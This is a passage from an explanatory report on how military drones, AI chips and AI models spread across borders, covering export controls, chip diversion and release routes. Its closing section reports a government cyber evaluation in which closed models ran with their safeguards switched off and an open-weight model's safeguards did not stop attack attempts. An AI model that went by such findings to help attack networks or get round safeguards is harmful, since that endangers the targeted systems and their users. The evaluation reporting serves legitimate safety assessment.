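Gilli and Gilli seem to have underestimated how much of the necessary organisation a supplier can provide. In 2019, Turkey sent Libya's internationally recognised government TB2 drones along with pilots, training and jamming equipment, and this support helped the government stop an assault on Tripoli. The government used the drones effectively without first building an organisation of its own, but it became dependent on Turkey.

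The article was also about large, expensive drones. The infrastructure argument is much weaker for the small drones that both sides in Ukraine now use by the million.

### Consumer drones

Buyers can often get consumer drones without any government approving an arms sale. Lawfare puts the average price of a commercial drone at a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. It reports that users as different as the Ukrainian military and Islamic State have fitted weapons to drones from companies such as DJI, the Chinese market leader. The Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham began producing its own drones in 2019.

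In Ukraine, both armies first used such drones to find targets and drop grenades. They then adopted first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers into the target. A small workshop can assemble one from a frame, motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a circuit board that controls the flight. Chinese firms make most of these parts for hobbyists.

In March 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones that year, roughly three times as many as in 2024. It budgeted about 110 billion hryvnias, or around $600 per drone. The whole planned purchase would have cost less than the package of 31 aircraft for India. The number of drones that reached the front may have differed from the plan.

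Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, two British analysts who regularly interview Ukrainian units, estimated in February 2025 that small drones caused 60–70% of the damage to and destruction of Russian equipment. They also estimated that 60–80% of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilots' skill. Both sides keep having to change radio frequencies and software to get past jamming, so an army that bought and stored a large number of drones might find many of them useless a few months later.

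China now restricts some of this trade. DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but dealers in other countries kept supplying both. In September 2023 the Chinese government began requiring export licences for certain drone engines, lasers, radio equipment and thermal cameras, and temporarily for some consumer drones. A year later it dropped the temporary requirement and added more components to the list. It also banned firms from exporting any civilian drone they knew the buyer would use for military purposes.

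Such a ban is hard to enforce because the same small motor can power a camera drone or a weapon. Ukrainian manufacturers have kept getting Chinese parts through intermediaries while making more parts themselves. In March 2025 the Ukrainian firm Vyriy delivered 1,000 FPV drones that it said it had built entirely from Ukrainian components.

Restrictions work faster against a firm that depends on one supplier. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American maker of small drones, which bought its batteries from a single Chinese source. Skydio had to limit customers to one battery per drone for several months while it looked for other suppliers.

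### The policy changes of 2020 and 2025

In 2018 the United States proposed that MTCR members treat slower drones as Category II. The members decide by consensus, and after more than two years some still would not agree. So in July 2020 the Trump administration adopted the change on its own for drones with a top speed below 800 km/h. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* notes that American weapons manufacturers had lobbied for such a change for years. The Biden administration kept the policy.

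On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of piloted fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that an American official told Reuters this would help the United States overtake Turkey and China as a supplier. Officials still consider each sale separately under both changes.

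The main objection is that other governments may reinterpret the rules too. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that looser rules on drones could make it easier to justify looser rules on conventionally armed ballistic missiles. The regime has been useful against missiles. Spector credits diplomacy based on its standards with helping to end an Argentine-Egyptian-Iraqi missile project in 1990 and to stop China from transferring certain missiles to Pakistan in 1992, although he says outside events helped in nearly every case. Dent and Rumley, of the Washington Institute, welcome the 2025 change but want it combined with new safeguards.

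CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones in the three years after the 2020 change. Soon after the change, the administration told Congress of planned sales to Taiwan and the UAE, but the UAE sale stalled in 2021 in a wider dispute over American conditions.

The effect of the 2025 policy is harder to judge. Saudi Arabia had asked for more than 100 MQ-9s that spring, and Reuters reported that the new interpretation would make the sale possible. By July 2026 General Atomics had signed MQ-9B deals worth $12 billion, according to Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI*. But the total includes contracts from before the change, such as India's in October 2024, so it is not evidence that the new policy increased sales.

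### Delayed or redirected

Until about 2011, a government that the United States refused had few places to buy an armed drone. Israel would not sell to most Arab states, and neither China nor Turkey had begun exporting them. American restraint may therefore have kept some Gulf states from getting armed drones for several years, but nobody knows how many would have bought them that early if they could have.

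Once China began selling armed drones, American refusals mostly sent buyers to other suppliers. Jordan had Chinese drones within about two years of joining the war against Islamic State. American drones might not have arrived any sooner, given how long France waited to arm its American-made Reapers.

Jordan and Iraq bought elsewhere, but they got less capable aircraft and had trouble with them. The American refusals may therefore have limited what the two countries could do with drones for longer than they delayed the purchases. The United States also lost some influence over how its partners fought, because it could not threaten to withhold parts for Chinese drones.

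Watling said in RUSI's *Pentagon is scrambling as China ‘sells the hell out of’ armed drones* (2019) that the UAE began buying Chinese drones after the United States refused to sell it armed ones, and that the Trump administration then relaxed its standards partly in response.

Turkey's response had the most lasting effect, because the country went from being refused armed drones to being their largest supplier. Western governments tried again to restrict it after Azerbaijan used TB2s in 2020. Canada stopped exporting the TB2's camera and targeting system, and an Austrian company suspended engine deliveries. Baykar switched to a Turkish camera system within months, and Turkey's exports continued to grow.

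### From borrowed drones to home-made ones

A country can have access to armed drones through a partner, as Libya's government did when Turkish crews flew drones for it. The United States similarly carried out drone strikes in Iraq to support the government while refusing to sell it armed drones.

Armed drones have spread quickly since 2011. Three countries had them ten years after the Predator's first strike, and another 18 obtained them in less than ten years after that. Small armed drones have spread further, to rebel groups that could never have bought a Reaper.

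Production of large armed drones has spread more slowly, although Iran and Turkey have joined the United States, Israel and China as important exporters. Serbia and Pakistan have said they will use purchases from China to start their own programmes. Russia, which already had a large aircraft industry and was at war, moved from buying drones to making them much faster. It began using imported Iranian Shahed attack drones in the autumn of 2022, and in 2023 it was assembling them at a factory in Tatarstan with Iranian designs and help. Russia has since taken over most of the production.

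The effectiveness of armed drones has depended heavily on the enemy. TB2s were very destructive against Armenia but of little use near the front in Ukraine two years later. The best pilots of small drones, and the engineers who adjust their equipment, have often been hard to replace, even when the drones cost only a few hundred dollars.

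## AI chips and the machines that make them

Nobody can make a leading AI chip from hobby parts, the way a workshop in Ukraine can make an attack drone. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that firms use to train and run large AI models. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to stop Chinese companies from getting the best of these chips and the machines China would need to make its own.

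The controls cover commercial firms because American officials did not think they could restrict only the Chinese military. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington research centre CSIS, explains that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives its armed forces access to the best commercial AI.

### Why so few firms can make them

A chokepoint is an input that few suppliers can make and that buyers cannot soon replace. The clearest one in chipmaking is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print a circuit pattern onto silicon. The narrowest line it can print in one exposure is roughly

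w = k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light and NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k depends on the manufacturing process and is hard to reduce much below 0.3. The best older machines use deep-ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and have an NA of 1.35, so they can print lines about 43 nanometres wide. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, so they can print lines about 12 nanometres wide even with an NA of only 0.33.

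A factory without EUV can still make finer patterns by exposing each layer several times with different masks, but the extra steps take time and produce more faulty chips. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes its "7-nanometre" chips this way. The name refers to a generation of chips and no longer matches any measurement on the chip.

EUV machines are extremely hard to copy. Air and glass absorb extreme ultraviolet light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. It produces the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. ASML shipped its first research machines in 2006, but chipmakers began using EUV in mass production only around 2019. The light source comes from an ASML subsidiary in California, which gives the US government some influence over where the machines go. The Dutch government has never let ASML deliver one to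 China.

The chips themselves are a weaker chokepoint because other companies can design them, as China's Huawei does. But Huawei needs a factory as good as TSMC's to compete with Nvidia on equal terms. It also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data and comes almost entirely from two South Korean firms and one American one.

### Four years of changing rules

| Date | Main change in American rules |
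|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for exporting the most powerful AI chips, and tools for advanced chip factories, to China |
| October 2023 | Stricter performance tests; limits on sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad and to more countries |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more tools; 140 more companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced |
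| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for China to buy Nvidia's H200 and similar chips |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad; licences for five more countries |

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore cut the A100's connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, kept its processing power the same, and sold it in China as the A800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises officials for relying on a specification that manufacturers could easily change and for underestimating what a company could do with many weaker chips.

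In October 2023 the government dropped the connection test and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

Nvidia's H100, its leading chip of 2022, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. It performs half as many on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. In general, a chip needs a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or at a lower TPP if its performance is high for its area.

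Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of 2,368, or 15% of the H100's. But it had faster memory than the H100 and was good at running trained models. The Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 and relented that summer, but by then Beijing was discouraging companies from buying it. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025) reports H20 sales of only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025.

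In the 1990s, American officials repeatedly raised the limit on computer exports because ordinary machines kept reaching it. With AI chips, they left the 4,800 threshold unchanged while Nvidia's best chips grew several times more powerful, so the gap between the chips China could freely buy and those Americans could buy kept widening. Rhodium Group's *All In* describes the 2023 changes as a bet that time favoured the United States, even as China tried to replace American technology.

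In its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips and also covered the trained parameters of some AI models. Industry and allied governments protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. For the next year and a half, it offered no replacement.

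In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has the H100's processing power but more and faster memory. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped controlled sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained unavailable to Chinese buyers. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

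Sellers had to show that Chinese orders would not reduce supplies for American customers, and they could ship no more than half as much of a product to China as they shipped for use in the United States. Every shipment also had to go through the United States for independent testing, which let the government collect a 25% tariff.

### Renting a chip in another country

Chinese companies could use Nvidia chips without owning them by renting access. The October 2023 rule stopped exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries for a Chinese company, but it did not explicitly mention renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as companies there built data centres that served Chinese customers over the internet. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor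 Export Controls Update* mentions an earlier case, in which iFlytek, a blacklisted Chinese AI company, rented access to A100s through third parties.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. The same limit applies to companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes. Dividing 12 million by the H100's 15,832 TPP gives 758 chips, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the figure as about 750.

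| Nvidia chip | Announced | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 and H200 | 2022 and 2023 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | About 36,000 | About 333 |

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the main training of a model it released in December 2024, on chips with the H100's processing power. The same training on 758 of these chips would take about five months. The threshold therefore allows useful work, but the leading American companies now train models on clusters more than a hundred times larger.

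A Norwegian data centre that rented 500 H200s to Chinese companies would need no licence, because the chips total 7.9 million TPP. If it rented them another 400, the total would reach 14.2 million and it would need one. The National Law Review (2026) explains that the requirement applies even to chips the data centre installed before the rule existed, because the rule also covers later changes of use. Putting the extra 400 in another building would make no difference if a network linked the two sites so that they worked as one.

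Exporters must also find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the government will presume that an exporter knew about a forbidden use if the data centre refuses to provide this information. The government also counts computing power rented by a non-Chinese firm, such as a Singaporean one, that is training a model for a Chinese firm. Systems that only recommend products or content to users are exempt. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

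The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. American-owned buyers there are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Exports to about 40 countries needed licences before this rule, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The United Arab Emirates has a separate arrangement that lets its government and approved companies receive chips without a licence.

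The government may have trouble defending the rule in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that officials had advised companies that providing computing power was a service outside the export rules. Officials had also supported a bill to give themselves authority over such services, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. They now say that some rentals of computing power have been illegal since 2023, particularly where a Chinese company was the main user of a data centre, but Morrison Foerster calls such claims "contestable".

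The rule had effects within days. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* relays reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and that Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments of chips that Chinese customers had designed. The rule also restricted Chinese firms' ability to have advanced chips made abroad, which had rested partly on their own declarations.

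The rule was unchanged in early December, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Congress is considering a bill that would require advanced chips to report their location.

### The H200, from licence to delivery

Licensing records are normally confidential, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee published some in November 2026. They show that between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved exports to Chinese companies of about 879,000 advanced chips, including H200s and AMD's comparable MI325X. Tencent could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. The Pentagon lists all four as having links to the Chinese military.

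Few of these chips had arrived by the summer.

| Date in 2026 | What officials, companies or news agencies reported |
|---|---|
| 14 July | "Very few" H200-class chips shipped to mainland China or Hong Kong |
| August | Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences |
| Quarter to 25 October | $2.4 billion of licensed sales of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200 |
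| Early November | About 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong; several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each |
| 17 November | Nvidia no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China |

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, made the July statement to Congress and called the quantity "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The later figures appear in Financial Express (2026), which took several of them from Reuters.

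These numbers are hard to reconcile. Nvidia was reportedly asking about $27,000 per H200 at the start of the year. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips, a tenth of the number approved. That fits reports that several companies each received 10,000. But the 600,000 chips reportedly in Hong Kong would cost about $16 billion, so unless that number is too high, Nvidia cannot have counted most of them as sales by 25 October.

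Beijing was the main obstacle by then. It wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and in late 2025 it was already considering making such purchases a condition of importing H200s. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that companies had to keep most of their American-approved chips outside the mainland. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, told reporters that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026).

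Nvidia did not explain why it stopped. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before, and Congress was closely watching the company's business with China.

American controls can therefore account for most of the delay before January 2026, but much less of it afterwards. They were still an indirect cause, because Beijing would have had less reason to refuse American chips if Washington had not cut off the supply earlier. Unlike the Soviet government, which spent scarce foreign currency on Western computers that its enemies did not want it to have, China's government refused chips that its own companies wanted and Washington had agreed to sell.

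### How much computing power China has

No public figure for China's total AI computing power is reliable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's known AI clusters and China about 15%. But its database covered only 10–20% of the world total, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose what they have. A count by location also leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

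Estimates of China's domestic production differ mostly because analysts count different things. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, expected about 800,000, largely because Huawei had a stockpile of processors from TSMC. The analyst Gregory Allen reported that TSMC had made more than two million of these processors for companies that were acting on Huawei's behalf, apparently without TSMC's knowledge. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how many chips Chinese factories could make, and the higher one to how many Chinese customers could buy.

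Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Each has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,800, roughly four-fifths of an H200's. The 879,000 H200s that Washington approved would have provided about 1.8 times as much processing power as Huawei's planned output of the 910C. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* likewise argues that H200 sales would give China high-end chips it could not otherwise get.

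Huawei is also improving its chips more slowly than Nvidia. According to plans it announced in September 2025, its first chip to match the H100's processing power will be the Ascend 960, due in late 2027, five years after the H100. Chris McGuire, a former White House official at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that the total computing power of the chips Huawei produces would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. McGuire favours strict controls, and his forecast assumes that Chinese factories stay short of good tools.

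Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips and has about 1.7 times the processing power of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system, but it uses almost four times as much electricity. China has been building power stations quickly, so the extra electricity is less of a problem there than it would be in most countries. But the system also needs more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's, and Chinese factories struggle to supply them.

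In a 2025 study, CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand banned chips were diverted to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Analysts estimate that Nvidia legally sold China about a million H20s that year. At CNAS's middle estimate, if most of the diverted chips were H100s or similar, they would have provided almost as much processing power as all the H20s.

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro with scheming to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, much of it servers with Nvidia chips. If complete servers cost roughly $40,000 to $60,000 per chip, that would be around 40,000 to 60,000 chips. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* also describes a long investigation into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, diverted chips. Megaspeed could legally buy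 chips for its own data centres until November 2026, when the government blacklisted it.

Some Chinese companies appear to have used chips that the United States never allowed them to buy. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese models, suggesting that developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. The patterns don't show where the chips were, so the developers could have used a rented data centre in Malaysia or a smuggled server in China.

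### Chips and chipmaking tools compared

Controls on EUV machines have held better than controls on chips. ASML sells only about 40 to 50 EUV machines a year, each as large as a bus, and its own engineers have to install and maintain them. Nvidia sells millions of chips through server makers and resellers, and buyers can use them without Nvidia's help. A customer in Shanghai can also rent time on chips in a data center in Johor, Malaysia. EUV machines can't be rented this way, and American rules also restrict the nearest equivalent, ordering chips from TSMC.

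Controls on older tools were much looser. China spent about $50 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, more than 40% of the world total, according to the industry association SEMI. Much of this spending was legal and went to equipment for ordinary chips. ASML's sales to China rose from 14% of its revenue in 2022 to 36% in 2024 as Chinese factories bought deep-ultraviolet machines ahead of expected restrictions.

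Allied governments also took time to follow the American lead. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) examines how toolmakers in other countries took advantage of controls that applied only to American firms to win Chinese customers, and recommends giving allies more incentive to adopt similar controls. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own tool controls in 2023, and the American rules of December 2024 exempted countries with similar restrictions from some requirements.

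Some advanced tools also reached China illegally. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for sending $126 million of equipment to a blacklisted Chinese company without a licence in 2021 and 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). The bureau had also ended an arrangement that let a few foreign companies send American tools to their factories in China without individual licences. It said it would let them keep those factories running but not expand or upgrade them.

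Phones give the clearest picture of SMIC's progress, because analysts can take them apart.

| Chip generation | First phone with a TSMC chip | First phone with a SMIC chip | Gap, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 nanometres | September 2015 | April 2020 | 4.6 |
| 7 nanometres | September 2018 | September 2023 | 5 |
| 5 nanometres | October 2020 | November 2025 | 5 |

SMIC was almost five years behind before the October 2022 rules and is about five years behind now. The controls have apparently not delayed its new generations of chips, though they may have stopped it from catching up. They have probably had more effect on how many chips it can make. TechInsights examined SMIC's newest chip, which SMIC had to make without EUV, and found that its circuits were less dense than those of TSMC's 5-nanometre chips. If the gap stays the same, SMIC's next generation should appear in a phone around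 September 2028.

Huawei suffered a clearer delay. In October 2020, just after American rules had stopped TSMC from supplying it, Huawei sold a phone with a 5-nanometre TSMC chip. It did not introduce another phone chip of that generation until November 2025, so the rules delayed this one company by about five years.

China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. News reports in December 2025 described a prototype in Shenzhen, built with the help of former ASML engineers, that could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 13 years to go from research machines to mass production. The Shenzhen team knows that the method works and can hire people who have done it before, but it has to find substitutes for parts such as the mirrors, which ASML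 gets from the German company Zeiss.

### Preserving a lead or speeding up substitution

Supporters say the controls preserve an American lead, while Nvidia and other critics say they push China to replace American products. Some evidence supports each view. Controls on chips gave Chinese manufacturers a protected market, much as Britain's ban on exporting spinning machines helped machine builders in Belgium and Zurich. The Chinese chip designer Cambricon had revenue of about 2.9 billion yuan ($400 million) in the first half of 2025, more than 40 times as much as a year earlier.

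Britain let continental workshops buy its lathes, so they could build whatever it refused to sell them. The United States, by contrast, restricts both chips and the best machines for making them. Chinese customers want more domestic chips than Chinese factories can produce, which is probably why ByteDance and Tencent still wanted H200s.

China was also trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and a second in 2019. A third, in 2024, was about as large as the first two together. Some of that increase was probably a response to the controls, but the policy began before them.

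Nvidia's sales in China dipped from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $5.8 billion in 2022, then climbed to $17.1 billion in 2024. China's share of the company's revenue fell from 26% in 2021 to 13% in 2024, according to Asianet Newsable. That fall is sometimes taken as a sign of substitution, but over the whole period the share fell because sales elsewhere grew even faster. Chinese sales were running lower again in the first nine months of 2025, when Washington restricted the H20 and Beijing discouraged companies from buying it.

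Studies of affected firms provide more evidence about the cost to American suppliers than about the effect on China. In a 2024 study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Matteo Crosignani and three co-authors followed American suppliers before and after the US government restricted exports to one of their Chinese customers. The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the government had not targeted, and the researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced them with customers in the United States or friendly countries. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in total market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell.

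Nvidia is an exception because it has had more orders than it can fill. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue over the next year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that the rule would not affect total revenue, since other customers were waiting for the same chips. Nvidia's licensed sales to China had been only 2% of its data-centre revenue in the latest quarter. If the shortage ends, refusing Chinese orders will cost Nvidia much more.

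The best econometric evidence on how export controls affect the country that loses its supply comes from the restrictions China placed around 2010 on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Laura Alfaro and colleagues found that industries elsewhere that depended on these metals responded with more patents and more exports. Restricting an input can therefore encourage innovation abroad. But those industries could often find other mines or use less of the metal, while a chip factory has no such substitute for an EUV machine.

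The controls on advanced tools have so far done more to preserve a lead than the controls on chips. The tool controls also make the chip controls more effective, because a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to wait for SMIC to make its chips. This could change quickly if the Shenzhen machine works.

### How far the chips have spread

Access to AI chips has spread fastest. Until November 2026, Chinese companies with enough money could rent Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia, often within a year or two of their release. Chinese companies can still rent small amounts without a licence. Companies in most other countries can rent Nvidia chips as easily as American companies can.

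Whether buyers get advanced AI chips has depended on their own government as well as the seller's. Chinese companies legally received their first H200s about two years after American customers did, and only in small numbers. Others got banned chips sooner through diversion. In poorer countries, American licensing is usually a smaller obstacle than the cost of the chips and the electricity to run them.

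Factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States make nearly all of the most advanced chips, and all three countries need Dutch machines to do it. China makes usable AI chips, but too few of them, and its best are still less powerful than one Nvidia announced in 2022.

China has continued to use AI more effectively than its supply of chips would suggest. Chinese engineers have learned to run large models on weaker hardware, although software written for Nvidia chips often needs a lot of work before it runs well on Huawei's. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that Chinese companies had come to rely heavily on chips they did not own. There is little public evidence of what China's armed forces have gained from these chips.

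## AI models: hosted services, downloadable weights and restricted release

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of advanced chips and often several months. It produces a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model responds to what a user types. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file, as people did with PGP. Most customers never receive the weights, because the developer keeps them in data centres it controls and sells answers over the internet.

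### What crosses the border

ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is a hosted model. When someone in Nairobi asks it a question, a data centre, usually in another country, runs the model and sends back the answer. Businesses connect to hosted models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. These customers can use the model but do not have a copy of it, and the developer can change the model or close an account at any time.

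The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, which takes about three hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. Running the model costs much more than copying it. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill ten chips, which would cost about $270,000 at the price Nvidia was reportedly asking in China. Many open-weight models are much smaller, and some run on a laptop.

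In a restricted release, the developer lets only chosen customers use a model, normally as a hosted service. The American company Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Answers | All access, immediately |
| Open-weight model | The parameters, to run and modify | Nothing already copied, though it can withhold the next version |
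| Restricted release | Answers, often with fewer safeguards | All access, immediately |

None of these routes gives a recipient everything it needs to train a comparable model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that Chinese developers who publish their weights still withhold the training data, data-preparation software and training code. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) adds that a licence may limit how users modify or redistribute a model. The Bucy panel would probably have ranked published weights with product sales, near the bottom of its list of ways to learn how to make something.

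Unlike an imported machine, weights let their owner fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples, for a tiny fraction of the original cost. A hospital can adapt a general model to its own records, or an army to its own reports, without knowing how to build one.

Some know-how still spreads, since developers of open-weight models often publish detailed papers about their methods. A rival can also use distillation, in which it trains its own model on another model's answers. This works even if the other model is available only as a hosted service. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A company that distils a model still needs chips and engineers, but it can skip some of the expensive experiments.

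### From 100 million users to 1.2 billion

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. The company reported 100 million weekly users a year later, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion by September 2026. The latest figure is about one user for every seven people on Earth, although some people have more than one account.

The internet took an average of six years to reach a country, according to the WIPO data. ChatGPT reached most countries within months. It needed no new equipment in those countries, because people used it on phones and networks that had taken decades to spread.

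AI use varies much more from country to country. Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use AI products. It bases the estimate on data from its own software, adjusted for other companies' devices and for people without internet access. In the second half of 2025 the share was 64% in the United Arab Emirates, 61% in Singapore and 28% in the United States. It was 24.7% across the richer countries that Microsoft groups as the Global North, and 14.1% across the Global South.

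Use in the South was 57% of use in the North in both halves of the year, so the two were growing at about the same rate, although Microsoft emphasised that the gap had widened from 9.8 percentage points to 10.6. The 57% figure is close to the 53% that Fink and colleagues found for the intensity of technology use in developing economies generally, though they measured quantities rather than shares of people.

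Usage of Anthropic's Claude is more unequal. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that a country with 1% more income per person used Claude about 0.7% more per working-age person. Under that relationship, a country with ten times the income per person would use it about five times as much. Claude's customers include many programmers, so its usage is a poor guide to everyday chatbot use.

Countries that American developers do not serve have turned to Chinese models. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of AI use at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. DeepSeek's app is free, and anyone can download its models.

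### How far followers trail on tests

Epoch AI, the research group, combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve that economists use for adoption:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because different models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, Epoch can estimate all the values together and compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

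The lag is the time between the first closed model reaching a given value of C and the first open-weight model matching it. Epoch estimates a lag of roughly four months for 2026.

Epoch used the same method to compare countries and found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models.

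Open-weight models are four months behind on average and Chinese models seven or eight, even though most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese. These averages differ because they cover different sets of models. Meta, an American company, published some of the strongest open-weight models of 2023 and 2024, when Chinese developers were further behind.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. A lag measured in months can understate how far behind a follower is on the hardest problems. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper on national AI capability, reports the results of a test of Kimi K3 that AISI and CAISI ran together in July 2026.

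| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network, out of ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Flaws in a browser component, out of 41, that let the model run any code it chose | 0 | 20 |

The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have got these results from those models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Although Kimi K3 is weaker than the leading models, someone who downloads it may therefore get more help with an attack than they would from a stronger hosted model.

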